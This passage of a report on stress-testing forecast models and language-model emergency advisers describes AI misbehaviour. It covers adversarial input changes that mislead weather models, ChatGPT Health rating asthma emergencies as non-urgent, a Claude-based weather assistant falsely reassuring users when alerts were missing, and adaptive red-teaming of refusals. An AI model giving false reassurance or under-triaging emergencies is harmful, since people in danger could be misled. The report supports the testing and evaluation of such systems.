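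Arif and colleagues stress that FourCastNet withstands random noise but not their chosen changes, which were smaller. The temperature change had 57 per cent of the noise's overall size, and the South American change had 11 per cent. But the noise affected 20 variables across the whole world, while each chosen change affected only one variable, and the South American change covered only about 6 per cent of the grid. On the values they altered, the temperature change was about two and a half times as large as the noise, and the South American change was about twice as large. The evidence that FourCastNet withstands noise also comes from the average of many noisy forecasts, in which individual errors partly cancel.

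*FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) provides a fairer comparison with random noise. Its method is meant to change the forecast at one chosen place and nowhere else. It separates the input into broad patterns and fine detail and puts most of the change into the detail, so that the altered map stays about as smooth in space and time as the original. The paper tests the method on FourCastNet and on CLCRN, which forecasts North American weather on a one-degree grid. For temperature, the target was usually 9 to 10°C above or below the original forecast. The random method added noise many times and kept the version whose forecast came closest to the target. The table shows how far each method's forecast remained from the target. Only figures in the same row are comparable.

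| Forecast altered | FABLE | Most accurate other method | Best random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, North America | 0.37 | 0.36 | 2.2 |
| Temperature, world | 3.0 | 0.63 | 38 |
| Sunlight, world | 3.9 | 1.5 | 62 |
| Rainfall, North America | 69 | 63 | 69 |

For temperature and sunlight, following the gradient worked far better than making random changes, even though the random changes were several times larger. FABLE gave up some accuracy at the target to keep its changes to the input smaller. For rainfall, it did no better at the target than random noise, although it disturbed the forecast elsewhere much less. In GenCast, by contrast, rain was the easiest forecast to change. CLCRN may be unable to predict very heavy rain from any input close to the original, so a search can fail because the model is limited rather than because it is robust.

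Deng and colleagues also tried three general-purpose programs for spotting unusual data. One detected only 7 per cent of FABLE's altered inputs. Another detected 95 per cent, but it also flagged about 54 clean inputs for every 100 altered ones it caught. Nearly all of a weather centre's inputs are clean, so this detector would raise too many false alarms to be usable there.

### What chosen errors say about natural ones

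Weather data always contain errors, so it matters whether a natural error could do the same damage. A simple calculation suggests that this would be extremely unlikely if the errors were independent. Let $g_i$ be the entries of the gradient. For small changes, the forecast quantity $J$ shifts by about $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$. If every $\delta_i$ is an independent random error with standard deviation $s$, most of the terms cancel, and the shift has a standard deviation of

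$$s \lVert g \rVert, \qquad \text{where } \lVert g \rVert = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i g_i^2}.$$

A search can make all the terms add up instead. A chosen change of the same overall size then shifts the forecast by

$$s \sqrt{n}\, \lVert g \rVert,$$

which is $\sqrt{n}$ times as much. GenCast's two input states have more than ten million values between them, so the chosen change is over 3,000 times as effective as a typical random one. Real forecasts do not respond in exact proportion to their inputs, but the calculation explains why searches succeed with changes that would be harmless if they were random.

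It also shows how a disturbance model can mislead. When errors are independent and each is measured relative to its usual size, the probability density of a change depends only on its overall size. The chosen change therefore has the same density as a harmless random one of equal size, and a smaller chosen change has a higher density. A search for the most likely failure would rate these inputs as very likely, although the chance of drawing anything close to one is practically zero. Lipkis and Agogino's objection to ranking aircraft failures by density applies even more strongly to a grid of ten million values.

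Natural errors are not independent, however. A faulty instrument can shift thousands of readings in the same direction, and because each new estimate of the atmosphere builds on the previous forecast, some errors carry over. The three studies therefore do not show how large the risk from natural error is. To measure it, a tester could sample errors that are correlated in realistic ways and count how often the forecast crosses a warning threshold. Alternatively, the tester could limit the search to a few parameters that describe natural faults, such as which instrument reads too high, by how much, and which data arrive late. With five such parameters, $\sqrt{n}$ is only about 2.2, so a failure found by search would be much closer to one that could happen by accident.

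A large change in the forecast after a small change in the input may be correct, because the atmosphere is chaotic and a slightly different start sometimes leads to a different storm. For one European storm, Xynthia, Baño-Medina and colleagues (2025) found that the gradients of an AI model closely resembled those of a conventional physics-based model 36 hours ahead. A tester can check by running the altered input through a conventional model. If that forecast changes too, the weather was probably hard to predict, but if only the AI forecast changes, the AI model is probably at fault.

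### Searching for a hotter heatwave

In late June 2021, a heatwave in the Pacific Northwest took the village of Lytton in Canada to 49.6°C, which was 4.6°C above the previous national record. Planners want to know how much worse it could have been. Climate scientists study such questions with storylines, which are physically consistent accounts of how an event might have unfolded. They usually run a climate model many times from slightly different starting conditions and keep the worst results. Fischer and colleagues (2023) ran 500 simulations of this heatwave and found one whose five-day average of maximum temperatures was 2.9°C higher than in their original simulation.

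Whittaker and Di Luca (2025), in *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models*, used gradient search instead. Their simulator was NeuralGCM, which calculates large-scale air movements from the equations of physics and uses a neural network for processes such as cloud formation. The search changed the state of the atmosphere on 21 June, eight days before the peak, and ran the model forward for 11 days. It minimised

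$$L = \beta\, \frac{T_{\text{ref}}}{\bar{T}} + \sum_i \lambda_i \left( \frac{\Delta x_i}{x_{\text{ref},i}} \right)^2.$$

Here $\bar{T}$ is the average near-surface temperature over the region during the last five days. A hotter heatwave makes the first term smaller. The second term penalises large changes $\Delta x_i$ to the starting conditions, and the constants $\beta$ and $\lambda_i$ set the balance between the two terms.

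After 75 steps, the regional temperature peaked at 38.9°C, compared with 37.0°C after 50 steps. The heatwave was up to 3.7°C more intense than the worst of 75 ordinary runs with random variations. When NeuralGCM started eight days ahead without any changes, its forecast of the real event's peak was about 6°C too cool, so part of the 3.7°C only made up for that shortfall. Whittaker and Di Luca also treat 50 steps as a third less computation than 75 ordinary runs, but each step has to work backwards through the model as well as forwards, so the real reduction is smaller, if there is one.

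There is fairly good evidence that the hotter heatwave is physically coherent. The real one developed when large waves in the high-altitude winds held an area of high pressure in place. Air sinking inside it warmed and kept clouds from forming. The searched version differed only slightly from the real one at first, but the differences grew over the following days. The waves became stronger, especially the pattern with three ridges and three troughs around the globe, and high pressure built over the region. The air near the ground there was drier, as it usually is in severe heat. Humidity, wind and surface pressure stayed within the range of the 75 ordinary runs, and the search produced the same kind of heatwave on a grid twice as fine.

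The starting changes were much larger than those in the GenCast test. In places, they reached 5°C for temperature and more than 5 metres per second for wind. Changes this large are acceptable because the aim is to find a different but possible 21 June, rather than an error nobody would notice. Whittaker and Di Luca point out that the ordinary runs varied by even more, up to 7.6°C and 12.7 metres per second. But these limits apply to each variable separately, and values that are each normal can still form a combination that never occurs.

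The searches on GenCast and FourCastNet give a stronger reason for caution, because they show that following a gradient is a very effective way to find a model's errors. A search for extreme heat will exploit any error that makes NeuralGCM too hot. The model's physics equations limit this risk, but its neural network could still be wrong in conditions unlike its training data. Whittaker and Di Luca recommend running a conventional weather model from the same altered starting conditions, which would also add the effects of dry soil. NeuralGCM leaves out these effects, which make heatwaves stronger, so they think their estimate is probably too low.

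### Turning the heatwave into a test

A hotter weather map is useful as a test only if a decision tool has to respond to it. Suppose a city has a program that opens cooling centres and calls in extra ambulance crews whenever the forecast for two days ahead exceeds 38°C. NeuralGCM's grid cells were about 300 km from north to south, so the tester would first have to estimate hourly temperatures for individual neighbourhoods. The tester would also need a model that predicts the emergency calls and power cuts the heat would cause.

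The program must also receive realistic forecasts, because in the real week it would have had only each day's predictions of the weather ahead. The tester therefore has to produce a new forecast for every day of the invented week, starting from that day's weather with realistic errors added. If NeuralGCM made those forecasts from the exact state of its own storyline, they would be perfect, and the test would be much too easy.

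The program may handle a milder week worse than the hottest one. It would open every cooling centre in time at 42°C, but it could do much more harm by doing nothing in a week when the forecast stayed at 37°C for six days. To find such weeks, the search should minimise the program's failure margin, such as the number of spare ambulances at the busiest hour, instead of maximising the temperature. If the program doesn't provide gradients, the tester can use gradient search to generate many different heatwaves and a black-box search to choose among them. Rerunning each week with a simple rule, such as opening the centres after two days above 35°C, would show which failures were avoidable.

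Even then, nobody would know how likely the week was, because the penalty in the formula favours small changes to the starting conditions, and small changes aren't necessarily probable. Whittaker and Di Luca suggest replacing the penalty with a measure from large deviation theory, the mathematics of rare events, which would favour the most typical route to a given extreme. The method would then be close to a search for the most likely failure. Specialists would still have to judge whether the result is believable, as hydrologists do with storylines of floods.

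### When a flood forecast looks accurate and misses the floods

Searching for failures in a forecast requires a definition of a bad forecast, and a test of a new flood model shows how much the results depend on that definition. *Hapi* (Zhang, Hutchison and colleagues, 2026) presents a neural network that forecasts river flow up to three days ahead on a 5 km grid covering the mainland United States. Each forecast takes 0.11 seconds on one graphics processor. In the main evaluation, the model received the recorded weather for those three days, so its rain input contained no forecast errors. A separate test added errors to the rain.

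The researchers multiplied the rainfall on the second and third days by $e^{\sigma\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise that varies smoothly from place to place and $\sigma$ sets its strength. With $\sigma = 0.5$, typical changes ranged from 39 per cent less rain to 65 per cent more.

They scored the results in two ways. The Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency compares the squared errors with the natural variation in flow:

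$$\text{NSE} = 1 - \frac{\sum (\hat{Q} - Q)^2}{\sum (Q - \bar{Q})^2},$$

where $\hat{Q}$ is the forecast flow, $Q$ is the flow in a reference reconstruction of the rivers and $\bar{Q}$ is its average. A perfect forecast scores 1. The other score, F1, concerns warnings:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}}.$$

A hit is a flood that Hapi predicted and that occurred. A 100-year flood is a flow that a given place has a 1 per cent chance of reaching in any year. These are the scores two days ahead:

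| Noise strength $\sigma$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSE, all flows | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.987 |
| F1, 1.5-year floods | 0.833 | 0.827 | 0.800 | 0.709 |
| F1, 5-year floods | 0.691 | 0.677 | 0.602 | 0.357 |
| F1, 20-year floods | 0.460 | 0.442 | 0.334 | 0.114 |
| F1, 100-year floods | 0.269 | 0.254 | 0.168 | 0.039 |

With the strongest noise, Hapi's overall score fell only from 0.990 to 0.987, but its score for 100-year floods fell from 0.269 to 0.039. It made about 49 mistakes for every correct 100-year flood warning, up from about five.

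The overall score doesn't show this because it combines all rivers and all days. Big rivers account for most of the variation in flow and change slowly, so a forecast that repeats today's flow scores 0.985 two days ahead. When Zhang and colleagues compared Hapi with measurements at 3,881 river gauges and scored each gauge separately, the median score two days ahead was only 0.165. The percentage of correct answers would be an even worse guide. On an average day, about 36 of the 414,795 grid cells exceeded the 100-year level, so a program that never issued a warning would be right 99.99 per cent of the time.

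The noise was random, so the test did not search for the worst case. It also doesn't predict how Hapi would perform in service, because Zhang and colleagues did not match the noise to the errors of real rain forecasts. The noise increased total rainfall by about 65 per cent on average at the strongest setting, so some of the drop in score may come from too much rain overall. But at $\sigma = 0.5$ the average increase was only 13 per cent, and the score for 100-year floods still fell by 38 per cent. Because the noise multiplied the rainfall, dry places stayed dry, so the test could not include a storm that the forecast put in the wrong valley. A single year of data also contains few 100-year floods, so a few storms may determine the result.

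Some of the worst errors occurred without added noise. During Hurricane Helene in September 2024, Hapi received the recorded rainfall, but in the grid cells with the highest flows its median forecast two days ahead was only 18 per cent of the reference value. The operational European system, which used forecast weather, did slightly worse, at 16 per cent. A tester should therefore examine the failures that occur with correct inputs before searching for harmful errors in the rainfall input.

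If a tester defined failure as a low overall score, a search would spend its effort on modest errors in the largest rivers. A better failure event follows the decision that the forecast supports, such as a flood warning that never came. For a place where the flow really reaches the warning level $q$, the failure margin could be

$$m = \frac{\hat{Q}}{q} - 1.$$

The margin is negative when the forecast stays below the warning level $q$. Dividing by $q$ gives a creek the same weight as the Mississippi. The margin also changes smoothly, unlike a record of hits and misses, so a gradient search can use it. In places where the flow stays below $q$, the sign is reversed, so a negative margin means a false alarm.

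Missed floods and false alarms need separate searches, because F1 weights them equally and few emergency managers would. If Hapi predicts a flood one day early, the prediction is scored as both a false alarm and a miss, even though residents who left a day early would be safe. A tester could instead count a warning as correct if it came up to a day before the flood and as a failure if it came after.

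Hapi can complete 10,000 runs in about 20 minutes, so computing time would not prevent such a search. Deciding which rainfall errors to allow is harder. Zhang and colleagues recommend evaluating Hapi with archived weather forecasts. Comparing those forecasts with the rain that fell would also provide the information needed to build a disturbance model: how large real errors are, how far they extend and how often they put a storm in the wrong place.

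## Language models as emergency advisers and as scenario writers

Someone with chest pains, or with floodwater coming up the street, can now ask a chatbot what to do. Chatbots run on language models, which are neural networks that learn to write replies from huge amounts of text. OpenAI says that more than 40 million people a day ask its chatbot, ChatGPT, about health, according to Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026). Such an adviser is harder to test than a flood forecast because each scenario is a message in ordinary words instead of a list of parameters, and somebody has to judge whether the answer was dangerous. Testers also use language models to write the messages and judge the answers, which saves a lot of work but introduces new errors.

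### A stress test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. The company said the tool "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026), but people can still ask it whether to go to hospital. Two days after the launch, a team at Mount Sinai in New York began a study that Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* calls the first independent safety evaluation of the tool.

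*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) used 30 medical scenarios written by clinicians. Each had one version with test results, such as blood values, and one without. The team sent ChatGPT Health each of these 60 cases under 16 conditions, which combined four factors with two options each: whether the patient was Black or white, whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. That made $60 \times 2^4 = 960$ messages, each in a new conversation.

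Every reply had to include a short explanation, a confidence level and a single letter. The letter A meant monitoring the problem at home, B seeing a doctor within weeks, C seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D going to the emergency department now. Three doctors had classified each case independently and then agreed on the answer. They accepted only one letter for half the cases and either of two neighbouring letters for the other half, which were borderline.

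On the cases with one right letter, ChatGPT Health did best in the middle of the range. It was right 93 per cent of the time when the answer was B and 77 per cent when it was C, but only 35 per cent for A and 48 per cent for D. It therefore rated 52 per cent of the emergency answers too low. That figure comes from 64 answers about only two medical scenarios. During peer review, the team added four textbook emergencies, and the chatbot got all of them right:

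| Emergency | Answers that rated it too low |
|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 28 of 32 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood | 5 of 32 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 0 of 128 |

With all six scenarios included, the share falls from about half to about one in six. Neither figure measures how often the chatbot misses emergencies in real use, because the testers chose the mix of cases. The asthma result is still serious. The patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times, and in one version the blood results showed that breathing was beginning to fail. The chatbot repeatedly noted in its explanations that the patient could still speak in full sentences, and it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It made this error in 28 of 32 attempts, so the error is easy to reproduce and study.

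The effect of relatives is also smaller than it first appears. In borderline cases, the share of answers that moved away from the baseline, mostly towards less urgent care, rose from 3.3 to 13.3 per cent when a relative's remark played down the symptoms. Ramaswamy and colleagues give an odds ratio of 11.7 (95 per cent confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), though the raw share only quadrupled. But the figures in their supplement imply that only about three of the 480 borderline answers fell below the lowest level the doctors accepted, so most of the shifts were from one acceptable answer to another. In clear cases that needed a doctor within 48 hours or sooner, the chatbot rated 13 per cent too low with the remark and 18 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

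ChatGPT Health can display a message directing people to crisis support. In the team's first scenario about suicidal thoughts, the message appeared in all 16 conditions without test results and in none with them, which suggested that normal blood values suppressed it. But when the team tested more scenarios, the message appeared more often with test results than without in one of them. The safeguard was erratic, but test results did not consistently suppress it.

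### Why a grid is not a search

The 960 messages formed a factorial grid, meaning the team tried every combination of a few factors chosen in advance. A search would have used many of those messages on the asthma case. It could have lowered the patient's oxygen level, lengthened the attack or made the patient stop for breath between words, until the recommendation changed to the emergency department. Doctors could then have compared the point where the chatbot's answer changed with the point where their own would. The team kept those details fixed and varied four others, most of which hardly affected the answer. For this reason, one reviewer objected in the paper's published peer reviews that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times".

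A search over messages would need a failure margin, and a single-letter answer gives it little guidance because the letter doesn't show how close the chatbot came to choosing another. The tester could send each message ten times and count how often the chatbot recommends the emergency department. Asking the chatbot for its confidence would probably not help. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found that 95.6 per cent of the confidence ratings were high, including those for all 23 emergencies whose urgency the chatbots underestimated.

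The grid makes the cause of a failure easier to identify than a search does. Each scenario appears equally often with and without each factor, so a difference between the averages points to that factor, whereas the failures that a search finds may differ in a dozen ways at once. Including test results made the largest difference. When a patient could safely stay at home, the chatbot said so in 66 per cent of answers with results and 5 per cent without. A grid can also show that a factor made no clear difference, as with race and gender here, although the confidence intervals were too wide to rule out a medically important effect.

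It makes sense to combine the two. A tester can start with a broad fixed list, search around the cases that fail, and then build a small grid around each new failure to learn which details matter.

### The dispute over the answer format

In March 2026, four researchers replied that the format of the questions had caused much of the failure. Patients do not normally ask for a single-letter answer. The messages had also told the chatbot to use only the information provided and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. A reviewer had raised the issue of the forced choice before publication and suggested allowing open answers.

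Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, first tested five leading language models on 17 scenarios in two formats. The models scored 6.4 percentage points higher on messages written as a patient might write them than on the exam-style format. This supported the criticism, but the scenarios were not the original ones.

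In a revision dated October 2026, the researchers reran the original 60 cases on six models and got the opposite result. Clinicians checked the rewritten messages and audited the language models that converted free-text answers into letters.

| Format | Correct, all 60 cases | Original emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original message and forced letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient-style message, free answer | 78.7% | 50% |
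| Patient-style message, forced letter | 84.4% | 21% |

Removing only the answer instructions from the original message changed little, so being forced to answer with a letter was not what made these models fail. When the message was written in the style of a patient, removing the instructions improved their scores.

The emergency column again rests on very few cases, two scenarios in two versions each. If each of the six models answered each case once, the three percentages correspond to 4, 12 and 5 answers out of 24. All 12 free-text failures would then be recommendations to see someone the same day, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues report this of every free-text answer rated too low. The scale has no letter for "today", so these answers counted as C. In 60 per cent of them, the model also asked the patient to check something and to seek more urgent care depending on the result. A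 single-message test can't show what would have happened after the check.

Whether advice to seek care "today" is a failure depends on the patient. For a person whose breathing is starting to fail, an appointment at five in the afternoon may be too late, but going straight to a same-day clinic might be enough. A tester searching for such failures needs to define them in hours and decide in advance how to count conditional advice.

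Ramaswamy and colleagues showed that the January 2026 version of ChatGPT Health repeatedly underrated one kind of asthma attack in their format, but not that it misses half of all emergencies. They argued that their error rate was probably a lower bound, because real messages are less complete and less organised. The replication gives some reason to doubt this, since patient-style wording with a forced letter answer scored higher than the original, although those messages did not leave out facts the way real patients do. Fraile Navarro and colleagues showed that the error rate varies greatly with the model, the format and the rule for scoring prose. They did not test ChatGPT Health, so their results don't show how it would have done in another format.

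The study log lists the model behind ChatGPT Health as a small version of GPT-5, and OpenAI has since released several newer models, including GPT-6 Astra. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a retest of ChatGPT Health. The closest substitute is the psychiatric test by Weilnhammer and colleagues, which covered 15 general chatbots and 112 cases. The chatbots rated 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5 per cent) too low, each time recommending care within 24 to 48 hours. Of all their wrong answers, 97 per cent were too urgent.

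Newer models were not reliably better in that test. Among four pairs of older and newer models from the same family, the newer model recognised more emergencies in two pairs, the same number in one and fewer in one. An agency that has tested a chatbot should therefore retest it after every update, including on any cases the chatbot failed earlier.

### Weather advice with and without the alerts

A medical message can contain all the information a chatbot needs, but advice about a storm depends on live data. A developer in Tucson, Arizona, tested his weather assistant during a flash flood warning. A version without access to official alerts reported that there were none, although the US National Weather Service had issued two.

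To find out how common this was, Fadurudeen (*False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, 2026) recorded real alerts in October 2026 and replayed them to the assistant, which uses Claude Sonnet 4.6. He tested 69 cases with an active alert, 32 quiet cases and 16 places outside the United States. He counted an answer as false reassurance if it said or implied that there was no alert or no hazard while an alert was active. The table shows four of the five versions he tested. In the fifth, the model received only a plain question about how to prepare, and in every alert case it asked what the user was preparing for.

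| What the model received | False reassurance during alerts | Any alarm in quiet cases | Moderate or stronger alarm in quiet cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts and the assistant's full instructions | 0 of 66 | 0% | 0% |
| Alerts and neutral instructions | 0 of 69 | 88% | 3% |
| No alerts, neutral instructions | 26 of 69 | 97% | 47% |
| No alerts, told to say it cannot see them | 31 of 69 | 100% | 47% |

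When the alert feed was lost, the model gave false reassurance in more than a third of cases. Even when told to admit that it couldn't see alerts, it did so in only 12 of 69 answers, and in 31 it still described calm conditions or no immediate threat. The program around the model could handle this more reliably by checking whether the feed is working and displaying a fixed warning when it isn't.

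The model raised needless alarms even when it had access to alerts. One added sentence, telling the model to say plainly when there are no alerts and not to invent urgency, cut alarms in quiet cases from 88 to 31 per cent. Removing the same sentence from the full instructions made almost no difference, so other parts of those instructions must also have helped.

Fadurudeen found two more faults by accident. The assistant did not check whether an alert was a test, and all ten of the "tsunami" cases in an early version of his data were test broadcasts. The limit on the model's output length was also so low that three alert cases produced no advice. A search that added more simultaneous alerts might have found this second fault deliberately, because complicated cases needed almost all of the permitted length.

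This is a small study with one rater, who also built the assistant. After a first round of labelling, he replaced his definition of false reassurance, and the full assistant's rate fell from 9.1 per cent to zero. He discloses this change and has released the answers for others to check. The recording computer was asleep for 77 per cent of the collection period, so it probably missed many short-lived warnings. The data include almost no alerts for tornadoes, hurricanes, extreme heat or fire weather, the hazards for which false reassurance could be deadliest.

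### What wildfire and disaster benchmarks add

*AI4Fire* (Zhao, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 models on a wildfire benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, and studied six of the models closely. As with the weather alerts, access to data mattered a great deal. When the six models answered questions about past fires from memory, none got more than 16 per cent right. With a tool for querying the fire database, all of them got at least 88 per cent right.

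In another task, the models predicted how many people would be working on a fire the next day. Repeating today's number gave an average error of 0.146, measured relative to each fire's usual staffing. All six models did worse, with errors from 0.157 to 0.193. When the models were also shown similar days from earlier fires, errors increased for five of the six, although only three of those differences were clear. Two models mostly predicted that staffing on the new fire would change as it typically had on the earlier ones. Choosing the earlier days by a better rule removed most of the added error.

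Repeating today's number could therefore serve as the baseline for deciding whether a bad staffing forecast was an avoidable failure.

In *DisasterBench*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested models on planning instead of single answers. They gave 14 models descriptions of 26 disaster-response tools, such as programs that predict flood depth or assess damaged buildings, and asked for step-by-step plans for 233 tasks. In the best result, 73 per cent of plans were fully correct. Accuracy fell sharply once a plan needed more than two steps. Part of that fall is expected because longer plans give more chances for error. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time would complete only about 53 per cent of six-step plans correctly. The first mistake was often choosing a tool that sounded right but did a different job, or giving a tool the wrong input.

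The scoring accepts only one plan per task, so it could mark a workable alternative as wrong. The models only wrote the plans, so the benchmark can't show whether a mistake would have harmed anyone. But it suggests that a search should begin with long tasks in which two tools have similar descriptions.

### Tests that learn from earlier answers

All these tests used fixed lists of questions, whereas in adaptive testing each answer helps decide the next question. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write test messages and another model to judge the answers of the system under test. The program first covers every category of risk, then concentrates on those that have produced failures. It also varies the setting and form of the messages to avoid repeating the same question.

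The program chooses categories partly by Thompson sampling, a standard way to balance testing known weaknesses against exploring other categories. In its simplest form, the method keeps a probability distribution for each category's failure rate, draws one value from each distribution, and tests the category with the highest draw. Suppose an emergency adviser has failed 4 of 10 tests about breathing problems and passed its only test about burns. If the method started by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, it would choose burns next about 36 per cent of the time, because one pass is weak evidence of a low failure rate. If the adviser passed many more tests about burns, the method would rarely choose that category.

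Adaptive testing found a higher share of failures than a fixed list did, and more serious ones on average, in every system where the two could be compared, including both systems that use tools and those that only write text. The tests covered general risks of language models, not emergency advice, but the method could be applied there by varying who is writing, which symptom comes first or what a neighbour has said. Zhang and colleagues stress that their results do not show how often failures happen in use. The results also depended on which models wrote the messages and judged the answers. Different judges mostly agreed on whether an answer failed, but agreed less on why or how badly.

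### When the judge is wrong

An adaptive test relies on its judge at every step, so it matters how often an automated judge reports a failure that isn't one. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) checked this unusually thoroughly in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, published in October. They started with 97 requests that a model should refuse, altered the wording automatically, and sent 1,836 altered versions to each of two models. Three automated judges voted on each answer. In 312 cases, the model had refused the original request but appeared to comply with the altered one. Three researchers then checked all 312 and found that only 19 (6 per cent) were real failures.

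In about half of the flagged cases, the alteration had made the request harmless, so answering it was not a failure. In most of the others that the researchers examined further, the model had not really complied. Many of the rest were disputed or unclear.

In a separate sample of 150 altered requests, 89 per cent kept the original harmful meaning, compared with 28 per cent of those the judges flagged. Searching for failures selects broken tests, because a model that behaves correctly on a broken test appears to fail.

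The same could easily happen with medical messages. Suppose a program rewrites an asthma emergency 1,000 times and accidentally removes the danger signs from 100 versions. The chatbot correctly recommends a doctor's appointment for those 100, but the judge still uses the emergency department as the right answer and flags them all. If the chatbot makes a real mistake in 2 per cent of the other 900, the judge flags 118 cases, of which only 18 are real failures. Moshood and colleagues created their messages without using the models' answers. An adaptive search could do worse, because it would count the 100 false failures as successes and produce more messages without the danger signs.

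The answer key can also be wrong. *AI4Fire* includes questions about aerial images of fires, and in 67 of these images the recorded maximum temperature was capped at about 187°C. Ground had to reach 200°C to be labelled as fire, so burning ground in these images was labelled as smouldering or free of fire. Zhao and colleagues counted 34 mistakes by their six main models on one group of questions, and 15 of those mistakes involved the capped images.

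Automated judges can also miss real failures. Fadurudeen first looked for false reassurance with a program that searched for phrases, but it caught only 4 of the 57 cases he later found by reading the answers. The rate it measured fell from 22 to 6 per cent when the model was told to admit its blind spot, but his own labels showed no reduction. Moshood and colleagues checked only flagged cases, so they may have missed others beyond the 19 failures they found. A tester should read a random sample of the answers that passed as well as those that failed.

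An automated judge can do about as well as a person if the question is narrow enough. Weilnhammer and colleagues used one only to identify how soon each chatbot recommended seeing a doctor, which is much easier than deciding whether the advice is safe. The judge agreed with two human readers 82 per cent of the time, and the readers agreed with each other 83 per cent of the time.

### Letting a language model write the scenarios

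Language models can also write scenarios for tools that are not chatbots. They may suggest conditions that no engineer listed as parameters, and, unlike evolutionary search, they can work from a written description of the tool.

In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) built a complete scenario-generation loop that runs on a laptop. One language model reads descriptions of the system, its surroundings and its safety requirements, and drafts four scenarios at a time in a format that a simulator can run. A different model criticises each draft, and the first revises it. Ordinary software then checks that the format is valid, and the simulator runs the scenario. If the system performs badly enough by a few fixed measures, such as the number of collisions, the loop prompts for similar scenarios; otherwise, it prompts for something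 unlike the recent ones.

This feedback is cruder than a failure margin, because the decision to stay close or move on depends only on whether a score crosses a threshold. The researchers found that a single model used as both writer and critic approved its own output too readily, and that small models tended to produce repetitive output. They report that the loop found more hazards than simpler ways of generating scenarios. The system under test was a simulated robot that visited numbered tiles in a round room while avoiding obstacles. Almost any arrangement of obstacles in such a room is possible, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a language model can write a believable flood scenario.

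The main difficulty in writing emergency scenarios is making them believable. *What Will Happen Next* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes errors that can occur when a language model simply continues a story, such as a car driving 500 kilometres on 5 per cent of its battery, or a pedestrian crossing on a motorway. The paper's program starts from records of accidents in other fields, writes an emergency for the field of interest, and proposes several ways it could continue. It compares each event with the most relevant fact in a knowledge base and rewrites the event if they don't match well enough. It then checks whether each event follows logically from the one before. A person chooses which branch to continue, partly to catch errors that the program misses.

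In scenarios about urban rail, these checks improved factual consistency by about 7 per cent and logical consistency by about 8 per cent over the baseline model. Experts also rated the driving scenarios highly. But the logic check, as the paper defines it, compares only neighbouring events. The motorway appeared in the first step and the crossing in the fourth, so every neighbouring pair might pass even though the story contradicts itself. The program also does not test a decision system. Its feedback makes stories more consistent but does not guide the program towards failures, so a tester would have to connect it to an adviser and a simulator.

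The most careful check of written scenarios comes from the psychiatric test. Two psychiatrists chose 28 combinations of a condition and a risk, and a language model wrote a case for each at four levels of urgency. A second run of the same model reviewed the cases and sent weak ones back for up to three rounds. One of the psychiatrists then read all 112 and rejected none. Fifty clinicians who had not helped write the cases rated their urgency, with five to eight ratings per case. At least three-quarters of the raters agreed on one level for 62 cases, nearly all chose one of two neighbouring levels for another 48, and they disagreed more widely on the remaining two.

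Without the outside raters, the study would have treated all 112 cases as having one right answer. On average, two clinicians agreed on a case only 63 per cent of the time, so a search that counted every departure from the intended level as a failure would have found many failures that clinicians themselves dispute. The messages were also unlike most real ones, because another language model wrote them and half were longer than 564 words, which is a lot to type during an emergency.

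For an evacuation adviser, a language model could instead propose the circumstances, such as a care home whose only bus is out for repair, and a simulator could calculate the fire and traffic. The fire would then at least follow the simulator's physics, and the model would supply only what people have, know and do. The missing bus would affect the outcome only if the simulator could represent it. Emergency managers could check every reported failure and a sample of the passes.

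Even then, the language model does not provide a disturbance model. It would produce a number if asked how likely the broken bus is, but that number would not be a measured frequency. Some researchers instead have language models turn crash records into tests, so that each scenario at least starts from a real event.

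## Checking whether a found failure could happen

Before an agency changes its evacuation decision tool because of a failure found by search, it needs to know whether that failure could happen outside the simulator. A failure may be false for three reasons. The scenario may be impossible, such as a wind that reverses direction every minute. The scenario may be possible but simulated incorrectly, for example if the simulator lets a grass fire jump a wide river. Or the simulation may be sound but the check that detects failures may be wrong, for example because it counts parked cars as residents still trying to leave.

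A faulty check is often the easiest problem to catch, because a tester can watch the run. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) used a check that flagged any run in which the centre of a car came within 2.5 metres of a pedestrian. The car's front bumper was 2.1 metres from its centre and its sides only 0.95 metres, so the check flagged pedestrians within 40 centimetres of the front bumper but also those about a metre and a half from the sides. Some of the flagged runs were therefore not near-collisions. Researchers who read chatbot answers that automated judges had flagged also found few real failures.

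Checks can also miss failures. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *ICSFuzz* that the collision detector in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, missed some real contacts. In one, the corner of a car hit a bicycle's rear wheel and knocked the bicycle over. They found such cases by adding a second check for overlap between the boxes enclosing the two vehicles, and the developers confirmed them all. In an evacuation test, two independent checks on whether fire reached an occupied road would be an easy precaution.

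### Why search finds the simulator's mistakes

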